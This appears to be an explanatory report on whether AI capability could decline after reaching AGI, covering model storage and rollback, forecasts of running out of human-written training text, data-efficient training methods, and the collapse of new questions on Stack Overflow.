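# Whether general AI capability could decline after it has been reached

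## What it would mean for general AI capability to decline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most human intellectual work at least as well as skilled people do, whatever machine or method it uses. Forecasters mostly ask when AI will reach this level of performance and how fast it will improve afterwards. They less often ask whether the level could be lost, meaning that the best AI in the world, or the best that people can actually use, could become worse than it was at some earlier date.

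Definitions of general AI capability differ. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, assume AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with tasks that psychologists developed for people. They score ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage, and average the results into an "AGI Score" on which 100% means AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another.

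The same objection applies to decline. A new model that was better at mathematics than its predecessor but worse at memory could have the same average score, and whether it had declined would depend on how the scores were combined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the well-educated-adult standard as requiring a system to match such an adult in every ability. Under that interpretation, AGI is easier to lose, because falling short in one ability is enough to fail the standard.

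No agreed test shows that any system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September 2026, after OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, gave Astra its highest score yet but cautioned that topping the benchmark does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This report therefore asks whether AI could fall back from AGI if it reached it. Because there is no confirmed AGI to observe, present systems provide evidence only by analogy, and how useful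 that evidence is depends on how closely they resemble whatever AGI turns out to be.

### How a language model is made

Most frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable in existence at a given time, have a large language model at their core. This model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. The weights make up the trained model, and a large model has many billions of them, stored together in a file.

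The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment for governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. They first collect and clean a huge amount of text. Software then splits it into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in this text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

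In post-training, developers keep adjusting the same weights with narrower material: worked examples, human ratings of the model's answers, and tasks where a computer can check the result and reward success, such as mathematics and programming problems. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent capability gains have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

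Once training stops, ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so every conversation starts from the same ones. To update the model, a developer trains it further and saves the result as a new file, which need not overwrite the old one.

The product also includes software that developers wrap around the model to give it search, memory, tools and filters, and this software can greatly affect performance. When ARC Prize tested Astra with its standard software, which treats all companies' models alike, the model scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next, as AGI Society reports. The 37-point difference involved no change in the weights.

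### Four kinds of decline

People who say that an AI has become worse may mean any of four things.

A stored model declines if the same weights perform worse than before on the same tasks. A vinyl record declines in this way because the needle wears the groove, and after enough plays the music crackles. For a model to do the same, something would have to damage the weights or the machines that process them.

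Decline between generations means that a newly trained model is less capable than the one it replaces. A phone app declines in the same way when an update crashes where the old version worked. The old version is undamaged, so the loss lasts only as long as people keep using the new one.

A model declines relative to the world when it stays the same while the facts, tools or opponents it deals with change. Similarly, a road atlas from 1995 can be in perfect condition and still show junctions that no longer exist.

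Available capability declines when a capable model exists but users get a weaker version or none. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound until 2003, and no airline has sold a supersonic seat since, although engineers still know how to build such an aircraft. Similarly, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had improved about as much as expected from its scale. Users lost little, because the later GPT-5 outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. Live Science reports that OpenAI also abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it already had, over safety concerns.

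All four differ from slower progress and from a plateau. Suppose the best AI scores 60 on a fixed test in one year and 70 in the next. A third-year score of 73 would mean slower progress, 70 a plateau, and 65 a decline. A model that improves less than its buyers hoped has still improved, though commentators sometimes describe such disappointing progress as regress.

Official forecasts cover little besides slower progress, plateaus and acceleration. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, level off, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. These four scenarios come from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which rates AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly equal to human performance. In its lowest scenario, "Progress Stalls", all nine ratings stay about the same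 from 2025 to 2030. Possible causes include limits to what larger training runs can deliver, a collapse in investment, and government policy that halts development. The report compares this scenario to the speed of ordinary airliners, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed near 500 knots.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a newer set of British scenarios from the Government Office for Science, describes futures in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and its key findings state without qualification that capabilities will continue to increase. Neither set includes a scenario in which capability falls. This is weak evidence about decline after AGI, because both sets stop at 2030, neither estimates how likely its scenarios are, and most of the scenarios end before AI matches people in every area. Still, there is a good reason to treat a plateau as the lowest outcome.

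### The argument from exact copies

A trained model is a file that a computer can copy exactly, so a developer can save a model when it performs best and load the same numbers years later. Human skill cannot be saved this way, so when a master craftsman dies, apprentices carry on with whatever they managed to learn.

Files get damaged because disks fail and stray errors flip bits. Finnveden and colleagues explain why this need not matter, even over very long periods. The simplest protection is to store each bit (a single 0 or 1) several times and read it by majority vote. If there are three copies, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the vote fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, it fails about once in a hundred million. The risk falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

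Error-correcting codes can protect a stored model more efficiently than plain repetition. The noisy channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that for long enough messages a suitable code can make the chance of error as small as one likes while increasing storage only by a constant factor. Running the model also needs protection, since one faulty step could spoil all the later ones. A computer can carry out each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. The number of repeats has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation a thousand times longer needs only a fixed number of extra repeats per step.

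These methods assume that the machine stores discrete numbers, as nearly all AI hardware does, and that errors occur independently. A fire or an earthquake violates the second assumption by destroying every copy in a building at once. An owner can guard against this by keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. The model would then be lost only if all the copies were destroyed at about the same time. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could do that.

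The last step concerns successor models. If a developer keeps every model it has trained, with capabilities C₁, …, Cₙ on a fixed set of tasks, the best model it can use has capability max(C₁, …, Cₙ). Training another model can raise this maximum or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. If the newest model turns out worse, the developer discards it and uses an earlier one. This is called rollback, a term that also covers returning to an earlier saved dataset when a later one proves worse. On this argument, a bad training run wastes time and money but does not reduce capability.

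Finnveden et al. argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve values and goals, rather than capability, for millions of years, by storing whole minds that can judge new situations and by building institutions of AI systems that stay loyal to those goals. They consider the storage argument solid and the loyalty argument less certain. The storage argument also applies to capability, because a neural network's weights hold both the model's skills and whatever goals it has. But a stored skill has no effect until somebody runs the model, so storage alone doesn't show that capability would at worst plateau.

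### What a case for decline has to break

The argument from exact copies needs at least six premises. A case for lasting decline has to break one of them.

1. An intact copy survives. Random damage is a poor candidate for breaking this premise, while deliberate deletion is a better one, especially where a company guards its weights closely and keeps few copies. Models with open weights, which anyone may download, are much harder to lose. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers cannot recall them after release, a fact they count as a safety problem but which also makes these models durable.

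2. Somebody notices that the successor is worse. Rollback begins with a measurement, and the measurements are poor. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real work, which arises partly because many models may have seen the test questions during training. A developer could retire a better model in favor of one that merely tests better. The mistake remains reversible as long as the old file exists, but someone first has to discover it.

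3. The hardware, the electricity and the people to run the model are there. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so a war or a trade embargo could leave intact weights with too few machines to run on. Finnveden and colleagues largely assume this difficulty away: by their definition AGI can do every job that people do, including producing energy and materials, and so an institution with enough AGI could maintain itself. Present models cannot, and an AGI that could do only intellectual work would still depend on human hands.

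4. Whoever holds the weights is willing and allowed to run them. A regulator can forbid a model, and its owner can judge it too dangerous or too expensive to offer. Decline in available capability needs nothing beyond such a decision, which makes it the easiest of the four kinds to bring about and usually the easiest to reverse.

5. The capability lies in a fixed file. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and executes programs correctly. As Finnveden and colleagues concede, it gives no protection against unwelcome changes that result from correct processing, as when a system learns from experience and its goals shift along the way. They worry about values, but skills could erode by the same route, and the economist Robin Hanson has claimed more broadly that adaptive systems rot. An operator can reset a learning system to an earlier state as often as it likes. Each reset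 also erases what the system has learned since, and Finnveden and his co-authors accept that constant resetting is incompatible with acting competently in the world.

6. The old model is still good enough. Rollback brings back the model exactly as it was, including its ignorance of everything that has happened since. Developers can patch this for a while by connecting the model to databases of recent facts or by training it a little further. A developer who rolls back again and again, because every successor disappoints, ends up with a model that never gets worse on the old tasks and fits the world less well each year. In the long run, keeping a capability means being able to train good successors, and that requires a supply of suitable training material.

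## The limited stock of human-written text

Developers train language models mainly on human-written text from the public web. Each generation of models has tended to use several times as much text as the one before, while the web grows by at most a few percent a year. Some researchers therefore expect developers to run out of new text within this decade. A shortage of new text would not by itself imply that AI would start to get worse.

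The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compare the amount of public human text with the amount developers use to train models. In the 2024 revision, they expect the amount used to reach the amount available between 2026 and 2032.

### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the amount of text on the web from the size of Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. All the inputs are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion, so the team ran a simulation that draws many possible values for each input. The median was 510 trillion tokens,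 with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjust for quality and repetition. Much of the web is spam, duplicated text or boilerplate, and models learn better without it. Based on earlier filtering experiments, the team assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the web text that remains after removing duplicates. Developers can also train on the same text more than once and still gain something, so the team multiplies the usable text by 3 to 5.

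Roughly a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, which leaves about 100 trillion. Counting these three or four times, to allow for multiple training passes, gives 300 to 400 trillion. Epoch AI's summary of the work puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, while the projection in the paper reaches the limit near 400 trillion. Both figures are larger than the number of distinct usable tokens on the web because they measure how much entirely new text would teach a model about as much as several passes through the existing text.

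On the demand side, the team looked at about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training datasets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, used 15 trillion tokens, which is a factor of 20 below the stock. At Epoch's growth rate the remaining time is

ln 20 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.4 years,

which leads to the second half of 2027. If the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, the date is mid-2026. If it is 1,000 trillion, the date is early 2029. Because demand grows exponentially, even a tenfold error in the stock shifts the date by only 2.6 years.

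The later years in Epoch's range largely reflect the possibility that demand will grow more slowly. Villalobos and colleagues made a second projection from computing power, which they measure in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and earlier research found that about 20 tokens per weight gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. Together these give a dataset of

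D = √(20C / 6)

tokens for a training run of C FLOP. A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. Limits on chips, electricity and money slow this projection down after about 2030. The team gives the two projections equal weight, which produces a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

Developers often train a model on more text than the 20-to-1 ratio calls for, which Epoch calls overtraining. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so a company with many users may prefer it even though training is less efficient. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up the stock by 2027, and overtraining by a factor of 100 would have used it up by 2025.

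### How the forecast has held up

The first version of the forecast was too pessimistic. In 2022 Epoch counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use all of it by 2024. Llama 3 alone was later trained on more than that. Epoch explains that later research showed carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from repeated text raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

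Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial check of the revised version. If the largest dataset grew by a factor of 2.4 each year starting from Llama 3, it would reach about 39 trillion tokens in May 2025 and about 100 trillion in mid-2026. The first figure was close to the 36 trillion tokens that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives for Alibaba's Qwen3, twice as many as for its predecessor. The data covered 119 languages and dialects. Besides ordinary web text, it included synthetic data and text that a model had extracted from PDF-like documents.

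The figure for 2026 looks too high. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two models in its V4 series on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, about a third of what the trend implies. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using about 12.5 trillion, less than Llama 3 had used two years earlier. Alibaba says it trained Qwen3.5 on considerably more data than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from slowing down*, so the largest dataset may well be above 36 trillion. The companies with the strongest models often keep the size of their datasets secret, so one of them could have reached 100 trillion without outsiders knowing.

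The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 overview, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. This is a hundredth of the computation at which Epoch expects developers to reach the limit, and at the recent growth rate of about 5 times a year, the gap would close in just under three years. By the formula above, a run of Grok 4's size would need about 41 trillion tokens. However, the formula assumes that all the computation goes into learning from text, which is less and less true.

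The slowdown in published dataset sizes is hard to interpret. Developers may already have trouble finding more good text, or they may have found better uses for their money. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are a ninth of Epoch's central estimate, so the public record does not show that anyone has exhausted the stock. Some later papers cite the forecast without its uncertainty. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an estimate for 2026, which is only the early end of the range.

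### "Peak data"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that AI had reached "peak data". He compared data to fossil fuel and argued that pre-training in its familiar form would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Villalobos and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had earlier put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats data as the real long-run limit, because the web grows roughly linearly while computing power for training grows exponentially.

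The comparison with fuel is useful for understanding AI's growth but misleading about its decline. Oil production falls after its peak because burning oil destroys it, whereas a developer can train a model on a web page and use the same page again for the next model. Peak data, as Sutskever uses the term, is therefore the point after which the supply stops growing much, and his argument doesn't require it to shrink.

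### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested how much a developer gains by reusing text. They trained about 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion weights, on limited amounts of text repeated up to 1,500 times. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before.

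A few repetitions made almost no difference. One model with 8.7 billion weights made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and a second model of the same size made a single pass through 178 billion. The first ended with a loss only 0.5% higher, although it had seen a quarter as much different text. With more repetition the gains shrank, and the team fitted this formula to the results:

effective data = U + U·R\*·(1 − exp(−R/R\*))

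Here U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four passes means R = 3. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses value, and it was about 15 in the experiments. Each pass is then worth about 6% less than the one before.

For four passes, the formula gives 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7, so the text is worth about 3.7 times its size in new text, compared with 4 times if every pass used new text. For 40 passes, R is 39 and the result is about 14.9. Training for 40 passes therefore takes ten times as much computation as training for four, but is equivalent to using only about four times as much new text.

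| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a factor of 3 to 5 for repetition, so multiplying it by 3.7 would count the same benefit twice. These multipliers apply instead to the amount of distinct usable text, perhaps 100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues stopped at a factor of 5 because going further takes a lot of computation for little return. Even raising the factor from 5 to the maximum of 16 would gain only about 16 months at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

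Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula also leaves out the damage that excessive repetition can do. After too many passes, a model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. They saw this in some of their own runs, including models that made 44 passes. The value of 14.9 for 40 passes is therefore optimistic, at least with their training methods.

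### Getting more out of fixed data

Researchers have since looked for training methods suited to a future with plenty of computing power and little new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to make the best model they could from 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual approach, more passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

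Two changes fixed most of this. The first was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero during training and makes memorization harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With that setting, larger models were reliably better, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions (ensembling). The same kind of extrapolation gave a loss of 3.34 for an unlimited number of models with only 300 million weights each, and 3.27 with further tuning.

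Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination. Running many models at once takes a lot of computation, but they trained one small model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the improvement from ensembling. Baron and colleagues extended this work with rules for choosing the settings at each scale. Using 100 million tokens, they got the loss below 3.20, while the earlier recipe they compared against never got below 3.35, and its loss rose again with more computation.

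A different model design may also help. Diffusion language models learn to restore missing words throughout a passage, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict the next word. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two on repeated data and finds that diffusion performs better when text is the scarce resource.

The 5.17-fold saving would equal nearly two years of growth at Epoch's rate if frontier developers could achieve it, but it is uncertain whether they could. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens in their main experiments, and Llama 3's dataset was 75,000 times larger. They extrapolate that the saving will persist with more data, but nobody has publicly tested this near frontier scale. Still, the results suggest that standard methods waste a good deal of what is in the text, probably because developers with fresh text to spare had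 little reason to use it efficiently.

### Private data, other media and paid experts

Developers can also look for data outside the public web, since the largest reserve of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that adding them to the public web would delay the limit by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will get to use much of this text, because training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, the writing is often low-quality, and the companies that own it compete with one another.

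The team concludes that the web has too few images and videos to remove the bottleneck. Counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, they estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Scientific measurements, such as genome sequences, exist in much larger quantities, but it is unclear whether learning to predict them would make a model better at language or reasoning.

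Companies can also pay people to write. Producing 70 trillion words in a year, an amount comparable to the main public archive of the web, would take 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the wages at hundreds of billions of dollars. Paid writers therefore cannot replace the web as a source of bulk text. Paying experts makes more sense where a small amount of material has a large effect, such as when a doctor writes the criteria for judging medical answers or a mathematician sets new problems.

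### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has changed AI development more than any other substitute for human-written text. In this part of post-training, the model tries each problem many times, and a program rewards it when its final answer is correct or its code passes a set of tests. People still have to supply the problem and a way to check it, but they no longer have to write out the solution.

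Villalobos and colleagues cite two early successes from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from machine-generated problems and proofs. DeepSeek published a clear demonstration for language models in January 2025. After ordinary pre-training, its experimental model R1-Zero learned from automatic checks, without worked examples or any other new human text. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16% to 71%.

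By 2026 the method was a standard part of training. DeepSeek builds separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, improves each one by reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to imitate them all. *No Second Run* (2026) uses checkable tasks to make material for pre-training as well. It converts more than 84% of the pull requests it collected, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared software project, into tasks that a computer can run and check. AI models then worked on these tasks, and 1.1 million records of their work remained after filtering. With similar records from other sources, this came to 134 billion tokens.

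That is a large number of solved problems but only about 0.4% of the tokens that went into DeepSeek-V4. The problems also began with human work, because programmers wrote the pull requests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company Cursor, contains further evidence that the two sources depend on each other. Cursor gave a smaller model three amounts of additional pre-training, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models that had learned more from the code gained more from the reinforcement learning. Training on checkable tasks seems to build on what a model has learned from text, and it is unclear how much it could achieve without that text.

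Factual knowledge is one area where text remains hard to replace. In DeepSeek's tests, the smaller V4 model came close to the larger one on reasoning problems when it could compute for longer before answering, but it stayed behind on tests of world knowledge. Repeated attempts can lead a model to a proof, but not to a fact it has never read, such as a town's population.

Many valuable tasks have no reliable checker. A computer can confirm that a program passes its tests, but no comparable test can establish whether a history book is insightful, a negotiating strategy is wise or a diagnosis took the patient's whole situation into account. In some cases the right answer becomes known only years later, and in others experts continue to disagree. DeepSeek handles such tasks by writing scoring guidelines and having the model grade the attempts, while training it to become a better grader. The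 company says this works well with only a small set of human judgments. But a model that grades answers may be prone to the same errors as the model that wrote them, in which case it would miss those errors and training would reinforce them.

If human-written text runs short, progress will likely be uneven. Models can continue to improve at mathematics and programming while improving more slowly at skills that depend on judgment or broad knowledge. This could delay AGI, particularly under definitions that require a system to match people in every ability, but the shortage would not by itself take away an ability that a model already has.

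### Why a shortage of text is not a decline

If a developer trained an AGI on all the available text and no new text ever appeared, the developer would still have the model and the training data. The data is as easy to copy as the weights, and the same text should be enough to produce AGI again.

The usual formula for how models improve leads to the same conclusion. The expected loss of a model with N weights after one pass through D tokens is approximately

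L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. If D stops growing, the last term stays where it is. A larger model still reduces the middle term, and the loss falls toward a floor of E + B/D^β. Epoch calculates that with 300 trillion tokens, developers could use this route to get gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation before progress levels off. The formula predicts a plateau, reached from below in terms of capability. As the experiments on repetition show, a developer who pushes too far can still produce a worse model through overfitting, but a test on unseen text reveals the problem, and the developer can roll back.

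The argument assumes that developers keep access to the text. If a court forbade the use of copyrighted books, or website owners withdrew permission, developers might have to train successors on less text than before. Web pages also disappear, and estimates of the share of links that stop working each year range from 2% to 16%, although archived copies survive. Losing access to existing text is a more plausible cause of decline between generations than running out of new text. Even so, the results of Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the loss would have to be severe to cause a decline. At the scale they tested, a developer who lost a random three quarters of a dataset could make up for nearly all of the loss by training on the rest four times. Losing a particular kind of text, such as all medical journals, would be harder to make up for.

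A shortage could also tempt developers to use inferior substitutes, especially the output of earlier models, which has its own risks. New models are sometimes worse than their predecessors at particular skills, with or without a shortage. DeepSeek compared the larger V4 model, before post-training, with its predecessor on 24 tests. The new model did better on nearly all of them, but its score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 63.9 to 59.2. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the drop, since the new model was trained on a larger and more varied body of text.

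Repeating old text or improving training methods cannot supply information about later events. Models trained only on the existing stock could keep their predecessors' general abilities, but their knowledge would become outdated, as it does in a model restored by rollback.

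## Stack Overflow and the shrinking supply of new human data

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask and answer questions and vote on the posts. Since 2008 they have built an archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which AI developers used to train language models to program. Many programmers now ask those models instead. The archive still exists, but hardly anyone adds to it, so the site is a clear example of AI reducing the supply of new data from a source it was trained on.

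### The effect of ChatGPT

Activity on Stack Overflow was already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares the site with four others whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT, to separate ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline. Two of them, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor even at advanced high-school mathematics. The other two are the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, although some people there used it anyway.

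The team used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change on the affected site and subtracts the change on the comparison sites over the same period. They fitted this equation to weekly counts of questions and answers, covering 48 weeks before the release and 25 weeks after it:

log(posts) = α(site) + λ(week) + β·T + error

The α terms account for lasting differences in size between the sites, and the λ terms account for events that affect all of them in the same week, such as holidays. T is 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of ChatGPT. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means 1 − e^(−0.163) ≈ 15% fewer posts on average over the six months. The effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by about 10%, but the statistical evidence for that drop was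 weaker.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too. They note that Burtch and colleagues, using a different method, found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks (*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*).

ChatGPT seems to have replaced good posts as well as poor ones, so the loss matters more than if it had replaced only trivial or badly written questions. The team looked at the votes each post had received after five weeks and found no change in the share of badly rated posts. Users who had posted between 1 and 100 times before cut their posting by a little over a fifth, and experts with more than 100 posts cut theirs by about 15%. Complete newcomers cut back least.

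In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed Stack Overflow until late 2025 and used an AI model to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about 33% of the questions were basic and 15% advanced. Three years after its release, 6.7% were basic and 53.8% advanced. Basic questions declined mostly in subjects on which the site already had plenty of material, where language models tend to answer best.

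Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a total that was shrinking fast. Stack Overflow received about 109,000 questions in November 2022 and about 4,000 in December 2025. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 a month to 2,200, a drop of more than 80%, even though their share of all questions rose.

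### The latest figures and other explanations

Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The September figure is 99.5% below the peak, and the first 24 days of October had another 808 questions. The recent counts are imprecise, but the problems are small compared with a fall by a factor of about 200. PPC Land (2026) used an earlier query that returned 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July, while the later query returned 1,705 and 1,175. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain the lower figure for July but not the higher one for June. CNews' *Самый главный сайт для программистов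 при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026) reports that the site was temporarily read-only in August, which would have lowered that month's count.

Some programmers blame the site's decline on its culture more than on AI. Moderators were quick to close questions as duplicates, and beginners often got a harsh reception. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, programmers also began moving to chat groups on Discord and Telegram around 2020, and Stack Overflow did little in response.

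These explanations fit the slow decline before 2022 better than the crash that followed. Stack Overflow had been unfriendly to beginners for years and still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022, but only about 109,000 in 2025. Three of the four comparison sites belong to the same network as Stack Overflow and work in much the same way, yet their activity did not fall nearly as much after ChatGPT appeared.

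However, the comparison covers only the first six months. After that, AI models became good at mathematics and available in Russia and China, so researchers could no longer use the other sites to estimate what would have happened without AI. Nobody knows exactly how much of the remaining fall AI caused. Some of it probably reinforced itself, since experts have less to gain from answering when fewer people read the answers, and people have less reason to ask when fewer experts answer.

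Stack Overflow's chief executive says the company is "far from dead", as ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) reports. In a longer reply, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that people now reach its knowledge through AI tools instead of visiting the site. In its 2026 survey, 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, and some said they came to check answers from AI. This is a reasonable defense of the archive's value, but it doesn't address the worry about new material, because people can keep using an archive that almost no one adds to.

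Not every site shows the same decline. Han and colleagues report no comparable fall in participation on Reddit, where people come largely to socialize. Wikipedia lost 8% of its human traffic in a year, but that figure counts readers, most of whom never edit. On GitHub, where programmers store and discuss shared code, *Coding Alone?* finds a weakening link between how much developers produce and how much they take part in public discussion. People can evidently keep producing software while explaining less of it in public.

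### Websites close their doors to AI crawlers

AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find. Website owners have increasingly tried to block crawlers, so the companies may lose access to new text even if people keep writing it.

Longpre and colleagues documented the start of this change in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains that supply AI training datasets. They conducted it through the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. Many site owners had changed their robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages not to visit. From 2023 to 2024, new restrictions covered about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and at least 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Counting the restrictions in websites' terms of service, 45% of C4 was restricted.

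A crawler can ignore a robots.txt file, so these figures measure how many owners objected, not how much text developers lost. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, added technical enforcement by blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also began a trial of "pay per crawl", in which the owner sets a price and a crawler that doesn't pay gets an error message instead of the page.

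Other owners sell access in bulk. OpenAI signed an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024 for access to the site's whole database, according to CNews. Reddit has signed similar contracts and also filed lawsuits, including one in June 2025 that accused Anthropic of training on its content without permission. Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in a recent quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising, according to PPC Land. By 2026 Reddit's executives were considering whether it was still worthwhile to supply Google with data, since Google was sending the site fewer visitors.

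Stack Overflow has a weaker bargaining position because its contributors publish under Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse their posts under certain conditions. Contributors also have complaints about the deals. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (2026) describes disputes over attribution and pay, as well as a moderator strike and vandalism of posts. License fees go to the company that runs the site, and they give contributors no new reason to keep writing unless some of the money reaches them.

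For the richest AI companies, these barriers mostly raise the price of new text. Universities and smaller developers may have to do without it, so their models could fall behind even if frontier models do not decline. The barriers also affect future pages more than old ones, since many organizations already have copies of the web from before the restrictions.

### Why a model needs new material

Without new material, a model becomes outdated as the world changes, even if the existing stock of text preserves its general abilities. For example, a model that finished training in 2024 may write code that would have worked with a software library that year but now fails because the library's maintainers have renamed half its functions.

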